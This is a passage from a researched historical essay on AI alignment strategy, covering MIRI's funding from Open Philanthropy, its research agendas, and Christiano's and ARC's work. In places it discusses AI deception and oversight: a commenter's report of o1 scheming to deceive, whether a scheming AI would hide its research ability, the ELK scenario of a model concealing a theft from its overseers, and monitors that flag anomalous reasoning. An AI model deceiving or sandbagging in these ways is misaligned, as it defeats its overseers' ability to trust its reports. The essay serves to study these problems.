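In ordinary machine learning, a system develops its own ways of making decisions as it learns to earn a reward or predict something. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning itself. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse, and the system wouldn't search for strange loopholes unless human reasoning supported doing so.

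This approach fitted the AI research of the time and was broad enough that Dewey would have been very surprised if nobody could use it on early advanced systems. It also didn't seem many orders of magnitude harder than what AI could already learn, partly because he accepted Christiano's argument that a system doesn't need to copy human judgement perfectly. A commenter cautioned that people can tolerate errors that become rarer over time in most learning tasks, but that errors about what people want could do much more harm.

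Another commenter thought the approach wasn't ambitious enough, arguing that only logic and mathematics offer extremely high certainty, so only something like HRAD could bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero. Dewey answered that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of proof. Successful HRAD might make more of the case for safety formal, he said, but people would still need to be confident that the actual program behaved as the theory described.

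Dewey went no higher than 75 per cent because the arguments were loose and people had done very little work on them. He thought it might be significantly harder to align a system far more powerful than a human if its rules of reasoning were learned instead of formally specified. He also allowed that parts of HRAD might be necessary, such as logical uncertainty or a version of Solomonoff's predictor that hostile programs can't exploit.

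Dai complained that Christiano's approach had received much less criticism than MIRI's. Dewey replied that the gap was smaller for the reasons to think each approach promising. He found Christiano's reasons more solid and easier to understand, even though Christiano was the only person giving them. Dai suspected that they were easy to follow because fewer people had questioned Christiano about problems such as competition from unaligned AI. I think Dai was right that being easy to understand is weak evidence here, though 100 hours without a persuasive case for HRAD is stronger evidence.

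### The weight he gave to MIRI's opinion

Dewey considered the opinion of MIRI's researchers an extremely important point in HRAD's favour. He had talked with them many times over five years and found them thoughtful, dedicated and usually right about the risks from AI. He wrote that it would be a mistake to give only, say, a 1 per cent chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. Their confidence significantly raised the lowest estimate he would consider.

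This could account for much of the final figure. If a funder thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that MIRI is right, and that a finished theory would almost certainly help in that case, that belief alone contributes nearly five of the ten percentage points. It is sensible to defer a little to people who have thought about a question for longer, but it means that Dewey's 10 per cent is not independent support for MIRI.

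### From 20 per cent to 10

Dewey published no formula for this last step. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose 75 per cent is the chance that learning to reason from humans succeeds, and suppose its success is independent of whether HRAD would help. In the 25 per cent of cases where it fails, HRAD keeps its 20 per cent chance of helping, and these cases contribute

$$0.25\times 0.20=0.05.$$

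The other 5 percentage points must come from the cases where the alternative works. If $q$ is the chance that HRAD still helps in those cases, then $0.75\,q=0.05$, so $q$ is about 7 per cent. This is consistent with what Dewey wrote, since he expected HRAD to have little left to contribute if the alternative succeeded.

The 75 per cent comes from a heading about which research looks more promising, and a person can be 75 per cent sure that one approach is better than another while expecting both to fail. Dewey did write that he had high confidence that something in this general area would work, but he gave no number.

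The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Dewey wrote that if he found serious problems with learning to reason from humans, he would become more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general and more optimistic that HRAD would help. If HRAD's chance rose to 30 per cent whenever the alternative failed, those cases would contribute 7.5 points and $q$ would only need to be about 3 per cent. We can't tell from the figures which of these he had in mind, if either.

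### How much money is a 10 per cent chance worth?

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from adding people to the field who deeply understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was poor at attracting them because few AI researchers liked it. But its unpopularity meant other funders would probably neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make more difference. MIRI could also use more money right away, whereas other technical safety grants had taken up a lot of staff time.

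Dewey was therefore excited to support some HRAD research. He wanted enough of it to produce evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to come across it and become supporters. If HRAD was more important than it looked, people would then be reasonably likely to find out. MIRI already seemed about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about using Good Ventures money to expand its HRAD work.

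Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also co-founded Open Philanthropy. It has no staff of its own. The couple had given away more than $5 billion through it by the time Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* came out.

Some commenters thought Dewey's own estimate justified more support. One of them, Eli, guessed that Dewey would have thought MIRI was about the right size whatever its size, and suggested imagining it at half or double. Eli would want as many people as were available working on any topic with a 10 per cent chance of being essential to humanity's survival. Another commenter, apparently Krueger, argued that Good Ventures should aggressively pursue every decent opportunity in AI safety, because it had so much money and there were so few of them.

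These arguments leave out how much more likely a bigger MIRI would be to finish the theory. Suppose that doubling its staff raised the chance of finishing in time from 10 per cent to 15. With a 10 per cent chance that a finished theory would help, the expansion would buy an extra

$$0.05\times 0.10=0.005,$$

or half a percentage point. A funder worried about human extinction might gladly pay for that, unless the same money could do more elsewhere. If Good Ventures really had more money than good opportunities, as the Krueger comment supposed, the case for expansion was better than Dewey allowed.

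### The grant of October 2017

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support, with Beckstead again as the investigator. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons why Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had expected.

One reason funding rose was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It called the review a significant update but said it would not generally make such a large grant for this reason alone.

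The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. In 2016, when it had not yet made many grants in AI safety, it chose an amount that it felt would accurately signal its attitude to MIRI. By October 2017 it had made several more grants in the field.

The review partly filled the gap Dewey had described in July, when he had no experts to vouch for HRAD as philosophers had for MIRI's decision theory. But one expert's enthusiasm for one result is limited evidence, and someone can admire the mathematics of logical induction without expecting engineers to need it. On balance, Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. However, it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it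 was from other work. A 10 per cent chance fits that description, so the grant does not imply that Open Philanthropy had rejected Dewey's estimate.

The size of the grant is harder to reconcile with his ambivalence about growth. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in each of the next three years. That implies spending of at least $2.5 million a year, compared with a budget of about $2 million in 2016. But the grant was for MIRI as a whole, and Dewey had assessed only HRAD. The grant was also below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016.

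Open Philanthropy usually provided no more than half of an organisation's funding, to keep the organisation from relying on it too much, so the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

### The later grants

A small grant followed in June 2018. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records $150,000 for MIRI to pay stipends to programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into AI safety. The grants for MIRI's general support were much larger:

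| Awarded | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,330,000 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about $3,850,000 |

The grants total about $14.6 million. The 2019 grant added to the 2017 grant, so MIRI had both for a time.

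Open Philanthropy published no new argument for HRAD with either of the last two grants. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020.

The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It preferred averages to majority decisions because they left more room for individual judgement. One enthusiastic member could therefore raise a grant substantially. If four members proposed $1 million for an organisation and a fifth proposed $6 million, the organisation would get $2 million, twice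 what most of the committee wanted.

Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found it hard to decide how much these organisations should get, and felt that it was not vetting them as thoroughly as it ideally would. It also thought individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations had gone. It would be a similar mistake to read the rising grants as a sign of growing confidence in HRAD.

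MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the foundation's contribution to the new grant as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders supplied the money. If Good Ventures also paid for the remainder of the 2019 grant, it covered almost exactly half of MIRI's predicted budgets, which was the usual limit.

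### After 2020

MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had decided to scale back alignment research. By its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), it had turned mainly to public communication and policy, and it did not know how many of its research funders would support this work. It asked for donations again in MIRI (2025), hoping to raise $6 million, and received about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds.

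Larger gifts arrived soon afterwards. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's gift was bigger than any grant in the table, but by then MIRI did only a small amount of technical alignment research, so the gift is hardly a late endorsement of HRAD.

The argument over the first grant resumed in August 2026, in the comments on *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the alignment field by Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018. Ngo considered agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress. Dai replied that a larger Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI in 2016 would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai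 cited the plan MIRI had stated around 2013 and said he could not remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. He also cited Taylor's account of MIRI trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out a pivotal act.

Ngo thought the order of the steps mattered more. MIRI intended to solve agent foundations before building anything, so if the theory proved too hard, the plan would fail without doing much damage. I find this a persuasive reply to the charge that the money would have been dangerous, provided MIRI had kept to that order. His argument doesn't show that the money would have produced a theory, and neither Ngo nor Dai estimated how much sooner a larger staff would have finished one.

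## How did MIRI's position change after 2017?

MIRI stopped expecting to finish the theory in time, and by 2024 it was asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders never came to believe that people could safely build such AI without understanding it. But MIRI had decided to leave a large part of the alignment problem for later even before its hopes for the theory faded.

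### What MIRI was willing to put off

In September 2016 MIRI's more optimistic scenarios still began with theory. As MIRI (2016) described them, a research community would first develop "a good in-principle understanding" of the problems and produce formal tools for tackling them. But the AI that needed this theory had become less ambitious. Yudkowsky now preferred a limited first system that could carry out a pivotal act, and the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) gives the reasoning, working backwards from a good long-run future:

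1. Nobody yet knows what the best long-run future is, so people need a stable period in which to work it out.
2. That period can't begin while AI projects still threaten to cause a catastrophe.
3. Ending the danger probably takes a new technology. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have an AGI do a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
4. This AGI should have only the capabilities those tasks require, because extra capabilities make it harder to align.
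5. Its developers need a lead over their competitors, and they need to know what problem each part of the system is working on.
6. They can know this only if researchers steer AI toward designs that people can understand.

MIRI aimed its research at the last step of the plan. The plan left the choice of a long-run future and "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" to the stable period. Christiano also hoped to postpone such questions until people were safe. But MIRI wanted developers to be able to account for all the important computation in the first system, and it expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align if nobody had planned for alignment from the start.

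### Did MIRI still mean to build the AI itself?

In an exchange with Ngo in August 2026, Dai cited MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team as an example of how bad people are at strategy and philosophy. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating it.

The older evidence favours Dai. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Its 2013 bylaws still provided for building such an AI "as necessary", although its executive director at the time hoped it wouldn't be necessary.

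MIRI later disowned the idea. Some readers had taken the steps in its December 2017 strategy for its own plans, and MIRI replied in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that it was "not trying to develop AGI" and wanted to help AGI developers choose designs they could align. Dai had only indirect evidence about 2016, which falls between these statements. Another participant doubted Dai's account because Yudkowsky has said in an interview that he did his crying in 2015, apparently meaning that he lost hope then. This is weak evidence against Dai's account, since people can carry on with a plan after losing hope in it.

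What happened later supports Ngo's point that a plan beginning with theory fails gracefully, since MIRI did not complete the theory and built no AGI. He also thought, less convincingly, that people who had solved agent foundations would be much less confused about strategy by the time they had to decide what to build. A theory of how an ideal agent reasons might clear up some strategic questions, but it wouldn't settle whether a small team ought to make decisions for everyone else.

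### The machine-learning agenda

In July 2016, MIRI's second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), listed eight theoretical problems in aligning systems much like those that machine learning already produced. Work on it soon stalled, and Taylor, who led it, gave her personal explanation in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, usually because a flawed method existed and she had a vague sense that people do better. Researchers had stronger intuitions about the older topics and a clearer idea of what a solution would look like. Before anyone found logical induction, for example, they could suspect that some method would handle logical uncertainty in the limit. One of the eight newer problems was to make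 a system pursue a goal in the outside world instead of its own reward signal, and Taylor wasn't sure that this problem had a recognisable mathematical form.

The agenda also got little sustained attention. While officially leading it, Taylor mostly worked on other things, including logical induction and the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. She preferred theory to experiment, and the agenda's problems turned out not to suit pure theory. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could have made progress on aligning machine learning. But she came away believing that the essential safety problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that people would need new concepts before they could choose the right problems to formalise.

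Her comparison also counts somewhat against HRAD. She described the machine-learning agenda as "going for the throat" because it addressed the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals. Researchers may have made more progress on the older topics partly because those topics left out some of the hardest parts of that problem.

### Deconfusion

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, restated the purpose of MIRI's work as deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. By 20 he could think about it clearly, although he was no better a mathematician than they were, because he could learn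 the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

Soares thought people were still confused in this way about AI. Nobody worries that a chess program will take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a board. Some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that means. Ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world even if they thought the forest was full of spirits, whereas a program with a perfect model of a chessboard does not. He argued that nobody can precisely state that part of the alignment problem until somebody can explain the difference.

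Soares expected the answers to give developers of an aligned AGI "an unobstructed view of the problem", not to tell them directly how to build one. This is close to the most modest of the goals that Rice distinguished, and it partly answers Dewey's complaint that nobody had applied such theories to real systems. Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction, but he didn't think it was meant to be useful to them. This answer leaves outsiders with even less to judge the work by. Soares conceded that for the moment they had to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

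### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky made a similar case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in October 2018. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and steering. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, thinks a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss.

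Beth studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth agrees, but she thinks that anyone who could really plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. With Newton's theory the answer takes one line. A ball fired horizontally just above the ground keeps its height if gravity is exactly strong enough to bend its path into a circle of the Earth's radius $R$. Its speed $v$ must therefore satisfy

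$$\frac{v^2}{R}=g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\sqrt{gR}\approx 7.9\text{ km/s},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

The cannonball stands for MIRI's work on tiling agents, which approve successors like themselves. Beth's colleagues are also trying to add up ever larger numbers of ever smaller changes in speed. They are working toward calculus, much as MIRI was working toward a theory of logical uncertainty.

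Beth puts the chance that existing designs will reach the Moon at roughly zero. She thinks that if people could prove that a rocket would get there through a perfect vacuum, they might add steering jets and have some chance of succeeding in practice. She also worries that steering fins will stop working at great heights, leaving a rocket on a bad course unable to turn round. MIRI had the same worry about methods of correcting an AI that work only while the AI is weak.

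The dialogue explains well why someone would study unrealistic agents before realistic ones. It is less persuasive about whether a theory exists to be found, since every reader already knows that Newton's laws exist and that Moon rockets depend on them. Nobody knows whether intelligence has an equally useful theory. The dialogue also leaves out why the theory should come first. One reader objected that engineers could launch things into space and see what happens, unless the first failure would be a catastrophe. The first people who tried to land on the Moon succeeded, as another reader pointed out, after a lot of trial and error on easier problems, but their engineers already had Newton's laws.

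A reply in the same discussion acknowledged that researchers in Beth's position could hardly tell whether they were four years from a solution or 20. That uncertainty matters a great deal if the solution is needed before capable AI arrives.

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a fuller restatement of the research itself, *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant. *Embedded Agency* organised MIRI's problems around the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has no clean boundary with its surroundings and is too small to hold a complete model of them. It has to reason about itself and its successors, and some of its parts may work against others. Most of these problems come from the 2014 topics, grouped differently. HRAD had no separate topic for the danger from an agent's own parts, although Taylor's argument about hidden reasoning depends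 on it.

### The private programme

Meanwhile, MIRI had begun a different line of research in 2017 that involved writing a lot of software. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters. Soares wanted a method that would apply just as broadly but produce systems people could understand and align, even if it couldn't match machine learning for speed or efficiency. MIRI could now use engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician, and it grew quickly. Its spending rose from $1.73 million in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020.

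MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, partly because an insight into alignment might also help people build more capable AI. Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether a new insight would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that the user knows how large an error could be. It doesn't speed anything up, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares's colleagues had also found that they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publication. He expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and convince donors, but to speed up the research overall.

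In December 2020 Soares announced that the project had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because progress had been too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff tried to rescue the work.

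Much of the project was private, so outsiders can't tell which of his explanations is right. Demski wrote after leaving MIRI that secrecy seemed to slow research significantly because researchers got less feedback. Soares had predicted the opposite. MIRI's spending more than quadrupled and its leaders still found progress too slow, which gives some reason to doubt that a larger grant in 2016 would have produced the theory much sooner.

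MIRI continued to study agent foundations, which the failure had not discredited. It singled out two public results from 2020 as especially interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their own method, but they had not gained confidence in Christiano's and remained pessimistic about most of the approaches that other people favoured.

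### Why not have AI solve it?

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was writing that the situation was "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Someone who doubts that people can finish the theory in time might hope that AI will finish it. Ngo had suggested that relatively narrow systems could do useful alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world, so they might be safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, included the idea in a summary he sent to Yudkowsky that November.

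In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky called the idea "just not plausible". He argued that an AI able to do better alignment research than people would be dangerous because of how powerful that work is, whatever method the AI used. He thought that asking for a system weak enough to be safe but strong enough to save the world was like asking for water that isn't wet.

He also saw little benefit in having the AI write plans for people to carry out. If it designed tiny machines and provided millions of characters of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, no human could check what all those instructions would do, so people could cause a disaster by following them. He thought plans simple enough to be harmless would also be too weak to matter.

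Shah suspected that this was one of the main sources of their disagreement. He expected AI to improve gradually, from shallow rules of thumb to deeper ones. At some stage, its plans might be useful while people could still notice if one led to extinction. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change once systems began to plan by predicting consequences. Yudkowsky's argument is strong for plans that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that every useful contribution to alignment research has to be impossible to check. A proof or a well-designed experiment can be hard to think of but much easier to check.

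MIRI had always accepted some delegation. Under its 2014 agenda, early systems could take over some of the work, and its 2017 strategy relied on an AGI for science and engineering. But Yudkowsky rejected giving the alignment problem itself to a system whose reasoning nobody understood.

### From research to a halt

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It changed its priorities because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope in politics, since the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. Some of its staff had also found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. When MIRI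 polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

MIRI no longer expected the theory to be ready in time, but it still thought the theory had to come before capable AI. If research can't go faster, the only way to keep that order is to slow AI down. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment with their present intelligence. They wanted to make humans smarter first, for example by running human minds as software, and let the smarter humans solve the problem. In a sense they now favoured deferring the theory too, but only if capable AI was also deferred.

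Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed and argued that MIRI could contribute more through research in the medium to long term. A reader of the announcement objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can seem stuck until someone finds the right concepts, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good reason for more people to try new approaches, but it gives less support to a plan that needs the breakthrough by a certain date.

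In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. It praised their work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from it in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both.

In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that a pause would give people time to finish. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it was good that the work existed. This suggests that lack of time wasn't the only reason MIRI stopped its support. If it had been, the prospect of a long pause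 should have made the research look more valuable.

A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but received relatively little, and individual researchers still seemed likely to have to apply separately. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he would continue to study when agents preserve their safety properties as they change themselves. He hoped the results would also help people work out when they can justifiably trust an AI. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport came out of this programme.

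MIRI took its new message to a general audience. The newsletter that announced the team's departure summed up Rob Bensinger's case against racing to build superintelligence as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares used those words as the title of their 2025 book. In 2026 MIRI still did only a small amount of technical alignment research.

### Second thoughts among the theorists

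Some people who had worked on agent foundations changed their views on parts of the debate. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, a researcher, apparently Demski, commented that progress in language models "points towards the Paul side of some Eliezer-Paul debates", meaning Christiano's side. The researcher would have expected it to be difficult to build a system that understands and cares about people's requests as well as GPT-4 does.

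The concession applied only to AI about as capable as GPT-4. The commenter thought that for such a system there is no clear difference between really caring about something and merely having an accurate model of what people care about. The difference matters more as systems become more capable, and the commenter thought people could already see o1 scheming to deceive. Yudkowsky's warnings were about AI far smarter than people, so the commenter did not think GPT-4 contradicted them. If the commenter was Demski, he had changed his mind about how hard it is to align some existing systems while continuing to work on the theory for later ones.

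An early contributor to agent foundations conceded more in the 2026 discussion of Ngo's history. This person had found the main result behind a paper on how programs can use Löb's theorem to cooperate, but no longer wanted to oversell the field. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to aligning the AI systems people were actually building.

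## How did the views of Christiano and others who favoured waiting change?

Christiano became far more worried about AI between 2017 and 2026, but he never concluded that a theory of ideal reasoning had to come first. By the end of 2016 he doubted that anyone knew how to make learning robust enough for his programme, or how to break hard tasks into easy ones. In early 2017 he joined OpenAI, where he led work on alignment and could try parts of the programme on real systems.

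His first results there came from a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their answers, and the robot learned to do whatever that network rated highly. The robot could do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. But the method alone could not handle work too difficult for people to judge.

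In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five small computing problems, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One problem gives a rule $\sigma$ for shuffling a list and asks where the item in position $x$ will be after many shuffles. An overseer who can't work out 64 shuffles directly can use the fact that

$$\sigma^{64}(x)=\sigma^{32}\big(\sigma^{32}(x)\big)$$

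and put two 32-shuffle questions to the current system. After six halvings, only single shuffles remain. The system learned from combinations of its own answers to easier questions, without seeing correct answers to the hard ones. It solved all five problems, somewhat more slowly than a system that trained on correct answers. However, the overseer was a short program that already knew how to split up each question. This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable, and very little evidence that people can divide up scientific research in the same way.

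### Why he stayed more hopeful than MIRI

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, gives his fullest account from those years of the disagreement. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, and said he had made the number up. His estimate was lower than anyone's at MIRI and higher than almost everyone else's. It covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to. He called the property such an AI lacks "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP in 2021.

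Christiano put the odds at roughly two to one that there was a serious problem. If there was, people might cope with it by trial and error, solve it on paper in advance (he gave this at least a one in three chance), or decide not to build the dangerous system. If each of these four hopes, including the hope that there was no problem, had an even and independent chance of failing, all four would fail only about 6 per cent of the time. Christiano recognised that they were not independent, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem would also be worse at refraining from building the system.

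He was not persuaded by the argument that good goals are a tiny target among all possible goals. Programs that can do your taxes are too, among all possible programs, and people manage to write them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people can check a tax return. Christiano himself said checking might fail if an AI only pretends to have the right aims, or if nobody has a test of success for the task.

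The two sides also interpreted the lack of a solution differently. Christiano thought many technical problems look hopeless but are solved after ten years of effort. He thought a cleanly stated problem about algorithms usually turns out to be either impossible or not that hard. But Taylor's experience with the machine-learning agenda suggests that much of alignment is not cleanly stated, and Christiano expected messy problems to need more work.

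In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting disaster. He agreed that AI systems might deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that people might not reach a consensus about the danger beforehand, and that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether AI could do useful alignment research before it became dangerous.

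Christiano expected AI to speed up research considerably before any system could overpower humanity. Developers can train AI on small research tasks with quick feedback and combine those abilities in larger projects. He doubted that a scheming AI would hide its talent for research, because training favours systems that do impressive work over ones that hold back. He also thought people could check much of the AI's research, since evaluating an idea is far easier than coming up with it in almost every field. Developers might get only one attempt at aligning a system that could take over, but they could still learn from earlier, weaker systems.

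The point about training is a good reason to expect AI to produce research, but a weaker reason to trust that research, because training on what looks impressive also rewards errors that reviewers miss. People can often check a proof, but it is harder to tell whether it proves the right thing, and much of MIRI's work consisted of looking for the right thing to prove.

### What does the model know?

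Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on how to get an AI to report what it knows. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know about the theft, because it has to work out what happens in the room to predict the video.

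So people train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A good reporter translates what the AI knows into an answer, while a bad one predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two give the same answer whenever people can see what really happened, so training on human answers does not distinguish them. They differ only when a trick fools people, which is when an honest answer is most valuable.

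In 2016 Christiano had treated a similar problem, "informed oversight", as one component of his programme, but he now made it central. Amplification might not solve it, because a network may learn from data in ways that no team of people and AI assistants could retrace step by step. ARC paid prizes for outsiders' proposals in early 2022, but none of the proposals solved the problem in general.

MIRI had asked years earlier how a program could identify diamond in its own model of the world. ARC's question is narrower, since its AI has to answer questions about one diamond, not fill the universe with diamonds. Still, Christiano now needed to solve part of a problem on MIRI's 2014 agenda.

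### From explanations to heuristic arguments

One way to catch the thief is to ask why the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond. In training, the reason is normally that the diamond is there. If the AI makes the same prediction for a different reason in a new case, a monitor could flag it without understanding all of the AI's concepts. But this requires a precise account of what counts as the reason for a network's output.

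A formal proof would be one kind of explanation, but ARC did not expect to find useful proofs about large trained networks. It looked for a weaker standard, the heuristic argument, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu described in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them.

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. About one in every $\ln n$ numbers near $n$ is prime. If the primality of $n$ told you nothing about $n+2$, both would be prime with probability

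$$\frac{1}{(\ln n)^2},$$

which implies about 6,200 pairs below one million. But when $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, and allowing for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Allowing for divisibility by 3 brings it down to about 9,400, and the remaining primes bring it to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. None of these steps proves anything, and each new argument can move the estimate up or down. ARC wanted a general algorithm that would take a set of such arguments and return a sensible estimate.

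In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel described the work as research into a "new proof system" that might solve alignment by explaining how models behave. It could also help with rare failures. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. An argument based on the network's structure might still give a reasonable estimate of the risk.

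This is very close to MIRI's question about logical uncertainty, which Christiano had worked on in 2014. Someone who has all of a network's parameters has enough information to determine how often it fails, but can't do the calculation. MIRI's logical inductor is reliable only in the long run, and there need not be an explanation for any of its probabilities. ARC wanted estimates that are based on stated reasons and sensible from the start.

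Christiano, the leading advocate of waiting, had therefore returned to theoretical work close to MIRI's, but he had not taken up HRAD. ARC assumed that developers would go on training networks they didn't understand, and it wanted a theory to explain those networks, whereas MIRI wanted one that would let people design a different kind of system. Dewey's main worry about HRAD was that it would be hard to apply. ARC's theory would be easier to apply if it worked, but like HRAD, it was still a research proposal in 2022.

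### The warning of 2026

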